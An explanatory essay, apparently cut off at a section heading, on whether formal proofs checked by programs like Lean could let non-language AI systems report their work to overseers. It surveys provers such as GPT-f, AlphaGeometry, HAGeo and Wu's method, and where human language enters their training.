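# Formal proofs as a way for AI systems without fluent language to report their work

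## Why an AI might report in formal proofs, and where language can enter

Automated theorem proving, the search for mathematical proofs by computer, dates from the 1950s. Many of its programs produce formal proofs, which are written in a logical language so exact that a second program, the proof checker, can test every step. Mathematicians use formal proofs to settle whether a long argument is correct, and engineers use them to show that software or hardware meets its specification. Formal proofs are also relevant to supervising AI, because a system with no fluent human language would need some way to report its work that people can trust.

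People supervise today's AI largely by reading what it writes. The dominant systems are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict sequences of symbols, mostly from human writing. They answer in prose, and many of them write out a chain of reasoning first. An overseer can read both, though either may be mistaken or leave things out. Some well-known researchers expect later systems to think in a medium other than human language.

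Two of them are David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading figures in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that language is enough in principle, because a model that keeps adding words to its own input can run any algorithm, but they doubt that it is efficient. They think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and they expect systems that learn from their own experience to find better ones, which may be symbolic or continuous. They also argue that a system trained to imitate human thought inherits human errors. For example, an agent that had learned from the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

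Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds a similar view for a different reason. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that current systems lack search and that a machine should have one component to propose solutions and another to check them. He says this search "should not be performed in token space or language" (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). It should instead use abstract, continuous representations, as he believes people do. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he wants to build systems around a "world model", which lets a system plan by predicting how an action would change the state of the world.

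These are forecasts, and investors have funded both camps. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. Silver's company aims to train by reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital. If such systems arrive, people will want to know what they have found, but there may be no reasoning in words to read.

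A formal proof is one form the report could take. Its correctness does not depend on the medium in which the system searched for it. A prover could do all its work in continuous vectors and still print a string of logical symbols at the end. The proposal is a formal output channel, through which the AI reports results only as objects that a program can check, so that nobody has to take prose on trust.

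### One small theorem in Lean

The best-known setting for this work is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. People have written a large library of definitions and theorems for it, called Mathlib. A very simple example of a theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, this is written `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, where `∧` means "and" and `→` means "implies".

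Lean uses one language for assertions and for their proofs. Every expression has a type, which says what kind of thing it is; the type of 3, for example, is "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of an implication is therefore a function. Here the function must take any proof of `P ∧ Q` and return a proof of `Q ∧ P`:

```
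example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line declares that P and Q are propositions and gives the formal statement. In the second, `h` stands for an arbitrary proof of `P ∧ Q`. `And.right` extracts a proof of Q from `h`, `And.left` extracts a proof of P, and `And.intro` joins the two into a proof of `Q ∧ P`. The second line is a proof term, which is a whole proof written as a single expression. The introductory tutorial for Lean proves the same theorem at greater length, naming the intermediate steps.

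A program checks the term mechanically by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement. `And.right h` has type Q and `And.left h` has type P, so `And.intro` yields something of type `Q ∧ P`. The whole function therefore has type `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, which matches the statement. If the prover had put `And.left h` first, the function would have had type `P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q`, and Lean would have rejected it as a proof of this theorem.

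People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, commands that move a proof forward by changing the list of goals still to prove. The same theorem by tactics looks like this:

```
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

| Tactic | What is known afterwards | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` |
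| `intro h` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `Q ∧ P` |
| `apply And.intro` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `Q` and, separately, `P` |
| `exact And.right h` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `P` |
| `exact And.left h` | `h : P ∧ Q` | none |

*Tactics*, a chapter of the same Lean tutorial, describes tactics as instructions for building a proof term, so they are not themselves the proof. The chapter proves another small theorem with five tactics and then with two, and Lean builds exactly the same term both times. Running the four tactics above also produces the function in the first code block.

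Trust in a Lean proof rests on the last stage, when Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean reference manual, only checks proof terms. A bug in a tactic may stop it from producing a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a wrong one. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, tactics therefore "do not need to be trusted at all", however complicated they are. Rocq, another proof assistant, follows the same design, which its manual calls by its traditional name, the de Bruijn criterion. The code that people must trust is kept small and separate, while the code around it can be arbitrarily complex. A neural network that suggests tactics is also outside the trusted part, so its mistakes cannot make the kernel accept a wrong proof either.

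### How a program finds a proof

Every step in the table was obvious, but harder proofs need steps that can't be read off the goal. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give an example from Metamath, a formal system simpler than Lean, in which every proof step substitutes expressions into an earlier theorem or an axiom. The goal is 3 + 2 = 5, and the library defines 5 as 4 + 1. A natural step is to apply the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. To match the goal, A must be 3 + 2 and C must be 5, but B could be any expression. Choosing 4 + 1 for B works because it leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5.

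Choices like this multiply, so with 32 candidate steps at each point there are 32¹⁰, or about a million billion, sequences of ten steps. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, call this combinatorial explosion the critical bottleneck of most early symbolic provers. LeCun describes the same problem in the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It was meant to solve any problem for which a program could check a proposed solution, but most interesting searches are too large to finish.

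Modern provers narrow the search with a neural network that has two outputs. One, the policy, suggests which steps to try next. The other, the value, estimates how far the current state is from a finished proof, so the program can focus on promising branches. Chess and Go programs work the same way.

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, keeps a list of open goals. At each turn it takes one goal, samples 32 steps from the policy, discards those that Metamath rejects, and adds the subgoals that the rest produce. It stops after 128 turns without a proof. The first version always took the goal whose steps had the highest combined probability under the policy. Each further step lowers that probability, so the search favoured shallow goals and spread wide before it went deep.

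The second version added a value. The checker can supply the training data for it without human help. Polu and Sutskever ran the prover on known theorems and labelled every goal it had visited according to whether the search had managed to prove it. They then trained the network to predict the label. Call the predicted probability f(g) for a goal g. A step often leaves several subgoals, and the proof fails unless the prover closes all of them, so the value of a goal multiplies the probabilities of the whole group:

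V(g) = ∏ f(g′), over all subgoals g′ that the same step produced.

If one step leaves two subgoals with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, each has a value of 0.18, the product of the two, and the program will rank a step that leaves a single subgoal at 0.5 higher. Other provers define the value differently. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, subtracts one point for every tactic, so its value estimates how many steps remain on the longest unfinished branch.

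After each round, the researchers added the new proofs to the training data and repeated the process. In two rounds, the larger network they tested this way, with 700 million parameters, went from proving 42.56 percent of about a thousand held-back theorems to proving 47.21 percent. Adding the new proofs without training the network to estimate the value of each goal raised the rate to only 43.15 percent, so most of the gain came from learning which goals were worth pursuing.

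This is the basic pattern of reinforcement learning from a checker's verdict. As in a board game, the verdict comes only at the end, and the learning method has to determine which earlier moves deserve credit. Many other uses of reinforcement learning need people to rate the answers, but this one does not. LeCun and Manyika note that programs and proofs are the cases where a system can run or check its own output. The loop doesn't require human language either, because the prover receives goals and produces steps, and the checker only accepts or rejects. Whether a given prover is free of human language depends on what happened before the loop started and on what surrounds the loop.

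### The argument in five premises

The case for formal proofs as a reporting channel rests on five claims.

1. A checker needs neither prose nor trust in the prover.
2. A program can find formal proofs without human language.
3. Provers that work without human language can be strong.
4. The formal statement says what people wanted to know.
5. A checked proof tells an overseer enough.

If all five hold, a future AI that is not a language model could still report its work in a form that people can trust. The five need different kinds of evidence, and success with one is little reason to expect success with the others.

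Premise 1 is the best supported of the five, and the evidence for it comes from how checkers are built and from their record of faults. A Metamath checker takes a few hundred lines of code. Polu and Sutskever wrote their own for speed, but they could export GPT-f's proofs to checkers that other people had written. The Metamath community then adopted 23 of the proofs into its main library because they were shorter than the existing ones, and it didn't have to judge whether the neural network was honest. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifying a language model's informal mathematics, by contrast, is still an open research problem. People compare the model's final answer with a known solution, or have another fallible system compare its steps with a reference proof. Checkers have had bugs too, but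 a small program gives people far less to inspect.

Establishing premise 2 requires an inventory of everything that went into a prover and, ideally, an experiment that removes the language. Taken alone, the premise is easy to establish, and two programs that used no text to learn from settled it in the 1950s. Martin Davis programmed a computer to decide statements about the addition of whole numbers, and soon afterwards Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic.

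Test scores bear on premise 3 only if they come from the same systems that support premise 2. A weak prover that never saw English and a strong one that started from a large body of human text do not together show that language is dispensable. Ju and Dong also observe that provers built for one closed domain, such as Euclidean geometry, often do not transfer to other areas without substantial changes. A prover can match the best human contestants in geometry and be no use in algebra. Anyone who hopes for a general reporting channel therefore has to say how much of mathematics a "strong" prover should cover.

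No checker can help with premise 4, because it concerns the match between a formal statement and a human intention. Even the small theorem above can fail to match what a person meant. "Ada packed the parachute and jumped" does not mean the same as "Ada jumped and packed the parachute", because English "and" often implies an order in time, which the logical `∧` never does. A person who wanted to know whether English "and" is reversible would therefore get a correct proof of a different claim. The gap is wider when the proof is about a machine, because the proof covers only a mathematical description of the machine. Similarly, *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that someone who wants a proof about a program to cover the compiled version that runs must trust the compiler as well as the kernel. The evidence on premise 4 comes from people who compare formal statements with the originals and count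 the errors.

Premise 5 depends partly on what overseers need, which scores on mathematics tests can't show. The proof term for `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` records why the theorem is true, but not how the prover found it, how many other things the prover tried, or what else the prover was doing. It doesn't even preserve the tactic script, since different scripts can produce the same term. Mathematicians often don't need this missing information, but an overseer may. LeCun's world models raise a further difficulty because they would mostly make predictions from noisy data, and "this action will probably have that effect" is not a theorem until someone has specified a mathematical model in which to prove it.

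### Five places where language can enter

Descriptions of a prover as "learning from scratch" or "working without human data" are hard to assess without knowing which part of the system they refer to. Human language can enter at five points, with quite different consequences.

Pretraining is the least visible way for language to enter. Before any reinforcement learning, many provers first learn to predict large amounts of human writing and code. Silver and Sutton, for example, present AlphaProof as a system that learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. They mention its early exposure to about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and the hundred million it then generated for itself. Its search may well be unlike human thought, but Hubert and colleagues report that the network had first trained on some 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which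 they regard as an essential foundation.

The second point is the supply of training problems. A chess program can generate all its experience from one starting position. Theorem proving has no such position, so a prover that learns by practice needs a large and varied stock of statements. Ordinary mathematical writing contains far more problems than anyone has written in Lean, so a developer can have a language model translate them, which researchers call autoformalization. Even a poor translation can be useful, because a garbled textbook problem is still a definite formal statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove. Language serves here as a source of variety, which a program might supply in other ways. Polu and Sutskever, for instance, wrote generators for arithmetic and algebra problems that used no text. They kept the generated proofs to about 1 percent of the training data,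 because a share of 5 percent made the prover worse on the library's own theorems.

Translation is also needed when someone has an actual question, and errors are serious then because the kernel will accept a valid proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the question. People can translate the question themselves, as experts did for the problems on which Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof. The prover then needs no natural language, but the people working with it must be fluent in Lean. If a language model translates instead, the person who asked must either trust it or read the formal statement. Whether people or a model translate, the translation affects premise 4 but not the prover's own abilities.

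Many recent provers also reason in prose first, sketching an informal argument and then turning it into Lean. The kernel checks only the Lean proof, so a nonsensical sketch does not affect correctness, but the prover's strength may still depend on the sketch. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to stop reasoning this way, so a high score from a prover that relies on such sketches gives little support to premise 3.

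The last point where language can enter is after the proof is finished, when someone wants it explained. Formal proofs can be hard to read, even for specialists. The Lean tutorial warns that readers of a tactic proof must predict the result of each instruction. A language model, not necessarily the system that found the proof, could write a summary. The summary cannot make a false theorem true, but an overseer who acts on it without reading either the statement or the proof is again trusting prose. How much that matters depends on premise 5. If the checked statement is enough by itself, the summary is a convenience.

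Pretraining, training problems and prose reasoning therefore affect whether a prover without language can exist and be strong. The other two points would need attention even if the prover itself had never processed any English.

### Language models that have read no prose

The term "language model" can also cause confusion. It refers to a kind of network and a way of training it, in which the network learns to predict missing or following symbols in a sequence. The symbols don't have to be words, so a prover described as using a "language model" may or may not have learned from any human language.

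Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, trained such a model entirely on formal expressions. They took about 360,000 statements from human-written proofs in HOL Light, a proof assistant. They treated each statement as a tree, in which a formula branches into its parts and those into smaller parts. They replaced one branch with a marker and trained the network to write the missing branch. To make the exercise harder, they also hid two other parts that the network did not have to restore. They cut each statement in many different ways, which produced about 26 million exercises. The model's vocabulary had 1,200 symbols.

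They tested the model on theorems it had not seen. One task was to supply a missing assumption. Given only the conclusion a + x = a + y, for example, the model should propose x = y. Its eight best guesses included the original assumption 41 percent of the time. When the task was to supply a missing side of an equation, they included the original 47 percent of the time. The tree structure mattered a great deal. Models that learned to fill in arbitrary stretches of symbols, regardless of where a subexpression began or ended, stayed below 4 percent on both tasks.

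Some of the model's guesses were true even though they didn't match the original. On the missing-assumption task, an automatic prover proved 26 percent of all the model's completions and confirmed that they were new. This is a lower bound, because the prover could prove only about 58 percent of the library's own test theorems. When the researchers added the provable completions from this task to the library, later proofs used 3,445 of the 3,857 at least once. One of the most used was the rule that b = a + c implies a = b − c, which people had proved repeatedly inside longer proofs but never added to the library as a separate entry.

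The experiment has two limits. First, the model only completed statements, and a separate prover did the proving. Second, some of the completed statements were only vacuously true. When asked for a missing assumption, the model could answer "False", which made the statement provable but worthless, since anything follows from a falsehood. This is a small example of premise 4 failing in a system that had not been trained on prose.

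GPT-f allows a more direct measurement, because Polu and Sutskever trained the same network with and without human text. The 700-million-parameter network proved 31.58 percent of the held-out theorems when trained only on formal Metamath data, compared with 21.16 percent for the best earlier system. It reached 39.61 percent after pretraining on general web pages, and 42.56 percent after further pretraining on code and mathematical writing. Pretraining on text therefore added about 11 percentage points for this network in 2020, about 8 of them from general web pages. Polu and Sutskever suspect that the network carried over features useful for formal reasoning, though they acknowledge that many of these may be shallow features of syntax. Even the version trained without text learned from human mathematics, since its training data came from a library of about 38,000 proofs written by people.

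## Olympiad geometry with and without a language model

GPT-f proved about a quarter fewer theorems when its network had seen no human text. Geometry offers a cleaner test because some strong geometry provers have never used human text. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. An average gold medallist scores the equivalent of 25.9 on the same problems. AlphaGeometry's neural network is a language model in the technical sense, but it trained only on formal expressions generated by a program.

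### A small language and a symbolic engine

Lean was a poor fit for these problems. At the time of the 2024 Olympiad, Mathlib still lacked notions such as the incircle of a triangle, so Hubert and colleagues left that year's geometry problem to AlphaGeometry's successor instead of AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry has its own language, which covers only plane geometry. Its basic objects are points, and nine relations connect them. For example, `cong a b c d` means the segments AB and CD have equal length, and `cyclic a b c d` means the four points lie on one circle. In the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the assumption that AB = AC is written `cong a b a c`. The goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

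A symbolic engine then derives every consequence it can, alternating between two components. One is a database of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". For example, if A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. The engine tries each rule on all the points in the problem, adds the conclusions to its list of facts and starts again.

The other component does algebra. Much of school geometry consists of adding and subtracting angles or comparing ratios, which would take a great many separate rules. The engine instead turns such facts into linear equations. It represents each line by its angle to the horizontal and each length by its logarithm, so that a ratio becomes a difference. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the step with three equations:

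a − b = b − c  
d − c = a − d  
b − c = c − e

The first gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. If the letters are logarithms of lengths, the engine has found two equal segments. It finds such consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving simultaneous linear equations, and passes them back to the rule database. The engine stops when neither component can add anything new, usually after a few seconds and at most a few minutes.

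### One added point

The engine cannot prove on its own that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, because none of its rules connects the equal sides to those angles. The network then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, as an auxiliary point, which is a point that the problem does not mention but the proof needs.

The engine runs again with two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides: AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both. Angle ABD therefore equals angle ACD. Since D is on BC, these are the two angles in the goal, which completes the proof.

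The engine could not have found D by itself, because its rules only relate points that already exist. Choosing D is like choosing 4 + 1 in the Metamath proof of 3 + 2 = 5, because infinitely many choices are legal but few are useful. On hard problems, AlphaGeometry repeats the cycle up to 16 times. At each stage, it keeps the 512 most promising sets of added points and runs the engine on each set. Its proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 Olympiad needed three extra points.

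### Training on random diagrams

To teach the network which points to add, Trinh and colleagues needed millions of proofs that use auxiliary points. Human-written proofs are scarce in any formal language, so they generated their own. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams using a set of constructions, such as "take the midpoint" or "take the centre of the inscribed circle", and the symbolic engine derived all the facts it could about each diagram.

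For each fact, the program traced which points the derivation had used. Sometimes these included points that aren't needed to state the fact. In one diagram, the engine used points D and E to prove that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, although both lines can be drawn without them. The program moved D and E from the problem to the solution, which produced a training example in which the solver has to add them itself.

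In three days on 100,000 processors, this procedure produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. None of the 30 test problems was among these theorems. The network trained first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million that used auxiliary points. It was small, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols.

AlphaGeometry learned nothing from prose, but it depended on human geometry. People wrote the deduction rules, drawing on earlier geometry programs, and chose the available constructions. Many of these, such as centroids and excentres, are there because generations of geometers found them interesting.

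### What happens when parts are removed

Trinh and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the system on the same 30 problems.

| Version | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with points from human-written heuristics | 18 |
| Engine and network, without the first training stage | 21 |
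| Engine and network, without the second training stage | 23 |
| Engine and network (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The engine is the same in the last six rows, so the differences come from whatever proposes the points. GPT-4, a general language model trained on a vast amount of human text, added one problem to the engine's 14, while the network trained on no human text added eleven. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer general models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did only slightly better, each bringing the total to 17. None of these three general models had trained on the engine's proofs, and this may matter more than the text they had trained on, since a useful point is one that lets this particular engine continue. The network also did worse when it had not first trained on the engine's ordinary deductions.

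The network's advantage is smaller on a larger set of 231 problems, many from textbooks. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7 percent of them, and the engine with human-written heuristics solved 92.2 percent. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who independently rebuilt the engine in *Newclid*, point out that the gap is 6.5 percentage points on this broader set, compared with 23 on the Olympiad problems.

### Random points and simple heuristics

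Choosing good points may not require a network. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the engine to run about 20 times faster. On its own, the engine solved 15 of the 30 problems. They then had a program add points at random and rerun the engine, up to 4,096 times per problem. This solved 25, which matches AlphaGeometry's reported score. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found an error in one of its proofs.

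Their own system, HAGeo, solved 28. It uses no neural network either, and its heuristics are simple. The program gives every point numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or the midpoint of a segment falling on a circle. Such a point is probably worth adding to the diagram. HAGeo picks at random among these candidates, with some arbitrary constructions mixed in, and adds points in six rounds before each new run of the engine.

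Thirty problems is a small sample, and most of these are fairly easy by Olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled 409 contest problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The percentages below are solve rates.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
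| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 92.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| All (number solved) | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

The comparison with AlphaGeometry is less direct than it looks. All the methods ran on a machine with 64 processor cores, and each run of the engine could last up to 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry also had a graphics processor for its network, but to fit the time limit, Duan and colleagues cut the number of candidates it kept at each stage from 512 to 16. AlphaGeometry also used its own engine, which is slower than Duan and colleagues' engine and, unlike theirs, cannot handle two names for the same point. Random points may have beaten AlphaGeometry because of this difference in engines rather than because the network's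 suggestions were worse than random.

The comparison between random points and HAGeo is fairer, since both used the new engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo's choice of points helped only a little on the easiest problems, but it more than doubled the number solved among those rated 4 to 5. More recently, in *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 2 billion parameters that also takes the diagram as an image. It solved 29 of the 30 Olympiad problems and 278 of the 409, which puts it between HAGeo's two totals.

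These results support premise 2, that a program can find proofs without human language, because a prover made of fixed rules and random choices needs no language. They also make geometry weaker evidence for premise 3, that such provers can be strong. If random choices are enough for 25 Olympiad problems, then solving them is little evidence of whether a network without language could learn the harder kind of invention that other mathematics requires.

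### Proof by algebra

An older method, which Wu Wen-Tsun published in 1978, uses no auxiliary points. It gives every point coordinates, writes the assumptions and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and uses algebra to test whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

The triangle with two equal sides shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes H = 0, and the equality of the two angles becomes G = 0, where

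H = c(2x − c) and G = y(c − 2x).

Multiplying out shows that c·G = −y·H. If H is zero, then c·G is zero, so G must be zero unless c is zero. If c is zero, B and C are the same point and there is no triangle. Real problems have many more variables, which the method eliminates one after another, but a successful run ends the same way, with an identity and a list of degenerate cases to exclude.

Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again on a laptop and solved 15, even though the software they used couldn't express four of the 30. Fourteen took under five seconds each. Together, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 21 problems, with a limit of five minutes for each. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry raised the total from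 25 to 27.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read proofs of this kind. People can still check them, because expanding both sides of an identity is mechanical, even when the polynomials are enormous. An AI system that reports its work this way can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem is true while leaving the reader with no idea why.

### Does starting from human text help?

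The most direct evidence on text comes from AlphaGeometry 2. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe a larger formal language, a much faster engine and about 300 million synthetic theorems for training. They tested it on all the geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, splitting some in two to make 50. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of these, while its engine alone solved 16. The first AlphaGeometry had solved 27, and an average gold medallist scores 40.9.

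One network of 3.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on the synthetic theorems. A Gemini model of the same size, which had already trained on public mathematical data, then trained on the same theorems. The two performed equally well on the 50 problems. The Gemini model made fewer prediction errors at first, but the difference had disappeared after 200 billion symbols of geometry.

In another experiment, Chervonyi and colleagues translated the whole training set from the formal language into stiff English, with sentences like "Construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear", and trained a new model on it. This model solved as many problems as one of the same size trained on the formal language.

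This contrasts with GPT-f, whose score rose by 11 percentage points after pretraining on text. The most likely reason is that GPT-f had much less formal data. It learned from about 38,000 human-written proofs, while AlphaGeometry 2 had hundreds of millions of examples and could generate more. With plentiful formal data, GPT-f might not have needed the text, just as AlphaGeometry 2 did not. If so, whether a prover needs human text depends largely on whether somebody can generate enough good problems in its field.

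Text did help in one way, because the model with prior mathematical training suggested somewhat different auxiliary points from the model trained from scratch, and a search that used both solved more problems than either did alone. AlphaGeometry 2 reached its score of 42 with such a mixture, so its final form relied partly on human text. A version with the first AlphaGeometry's set-up, in which the network starts from scratch, solved 38.

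### Getting the problem into the formal language

AlphaGeometry does not accept problems in English, so people translated them for the first version. They could express only three quarters of the Olympiad's geometry problems, not counting combinatorial ones. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues also tried using Gemini as a translator. They gave it several dozen examples, then asked it to translate each problem five times and combine the results into one translation. Gemini successfully translated 33 of 44 problems and made almost no mistakes on easier ones.

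Duan and colleagues had much less success with GPT-4o when they assembled their 409 problems. Only about half of the contest problems they collected could be expressed in their language. The model produced a translation that passed a numerical test in fewer than 20 percent of cases, and people had to repair the rest by hand. For the test, a program draws the diagram with actual coordinates and measures whether the conclusion holds.

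The numerical test catches any translation that has become false, but not one that has become a different true statement. For example, in Problem 1 from the 2004 Olympiad, contestants had to prove that a certain point lies between B and C, but the first AlphaGeometry's formal version requires only that it lie on the line through them. AlphaGeometry proved the formal statement and found that one of its assumptions was unnecessary, but its proof only partly solves the original problem. This is a mild failure of premise 4, and the prover did not contribute to it.

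### A faulty step in a published proof

Duan and colleagues deducted a point from AlphaGeometry because of its published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 Olympiad. By the ninth step, the proof has two equalities:

∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE.

From these, and from some facts about which points share a line, the engine derived ∠OPM = ∠ODE. That would follow if ∠ONM and ∠ONE were the same angle, which requires M, N and E to lie on one line, but nothing earlier in the proof establishes this. The theorem is true, since it is an Olympiad problem, but AlphaGeometry had not proved it. Duan and colleagues suspect a mistake in the code. They had an IMO gold medallist read all of HAGeo's proofs for the same 30 problems.

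Sicca and colleagues had already found related weaknesses when they examined the code. The programmers had written some of the engine's rules directly into its 16,000 lines of code without listing them, so some steps in the printed proofs had no stated reason. The engine also read certain facts off the diagram without mentioning them, such as whether two triangles run clockwise or anticlockwise.

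The published proof of Problem 2 from the 2009 Olympiad introduces a point D where two circles cross. Two circles can cross at two points, and the proof does not specify which one is D. The software had picked one at random, and with the other, a later step is false. Newclid, the rebuilt version of the software, states such conditions explicitly.

A kernel like Lean's, which is separate from whatever found the proof, is designed to catch such errors. In AlphaGeometry, the engine that finds a deduction is also the only check on whether it is valid. Even the tool that Chervonyi and colleagues built to check individual steps runs the engine again with a single rule, so a mistake in that rule would pass both times. The rules are also theorems about circles and triangles rather than axioms, and people have to take each one on trust.

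By the standard of premise 1, AlphaGeometry's output is a readable argument in symbols, but not yet a formal proof that a sceptic can check without trusting the prover. Engineers seem able to close this gap. Li and colleagues propose connecting their geometry engine to Lean as future work. Until someone makes such a connection, scoring Olympiad geometry correctly will still depend partly on human readers.

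### Why geometry is a special case

Geometry suits these methods unusually well because a few relations between points are enough to state most of its contest problems. Even after Chervonyi and colleagues extended the formal language, it could not express 12 percent of the Olympiad's geometry problems, including those about solids, inequalities or an unspecified number of points.

A diagram also provides a quick way to test whether a statement is true. If an equation between lengths or angles holds to many decimal places in a randomly drawn diagram, it almost certainly holds in general. The engine can discard false candidates before it tries to prove them, and HAGeo can find promising points by measurement. A claim about all prime numbers has no such diagram. A program can try small cases, but many false claims hold in those too. Geometry also has Wu's method, which can decide any theorem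 in the 30-problem set with enough time and memory, while no such procedure exists for mathematics as a whole.

Even in this favourable setting, the methods weaken as problems get harder. With 8,192 attempts each, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or above. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of a different set of 30 problems, drawn from the harder ones on the lists from which the Olympiad chooses. Chervonyi and colleagues trace two of its failures on actual Olympiad problems to techniques missing from the engine, such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. The prover could in theory manage without them, but its proofs would be longer and need more added points.

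According to Trinh and colleagues, repeating their approach in another field would require a formal version of the field's objects, a way to generate random problems, a symbolic engine that derives the routine consequences, and a way to trace which assumptions each consequence used. They expect combinatorics to be difficult, starting with the formal version of its objects. Ju and Dong likewise attribute AlphaGeometry's success to its specialised engine and its supply of synthetic data. A prover for general mathematics can't rely on having either, so it has to learn the routine steps as well as the inventive ones, and it needs another source of practice problems.

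## Provers that learn from axioms or formal problems alone

Outside geometry, programs without language first had success with pure search. In 1996, a program called EQP, which William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Herbert Robbins had asked whether three short equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of an operation + make no difference. The third concerns an operation n, which plays the part of "not":

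n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The logician Alfred Tarski had worked on the problem without success. Mathematicians later showed that proving a simpler intermediate result would be enough. EQP found a proof after about eight days by combining equations to derive new ones.

SAT solvers, another kind of search program, decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables meets a list of conditions. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Each number has one variable and each triple has two conditions. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red and must not all be blue. The solver found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists for the numbers up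 to 7,825.

The certificate for the second result took up about 200 terabytes. In its basic form, such a certificate is a list of further conditions that follow from the original ones. To check each condition, a program assumes that it fails and follows the forced choices until they contradict each other. Nobody could read the whole certificate, but the program that checks it can be simple.

These methods suit problems that reduce to a few equations or a finite list of cases. Most mathematics draws on many definitions and earlier theorems, so researchers have turned to provers that learn.

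### Learning from a stock of formal problems

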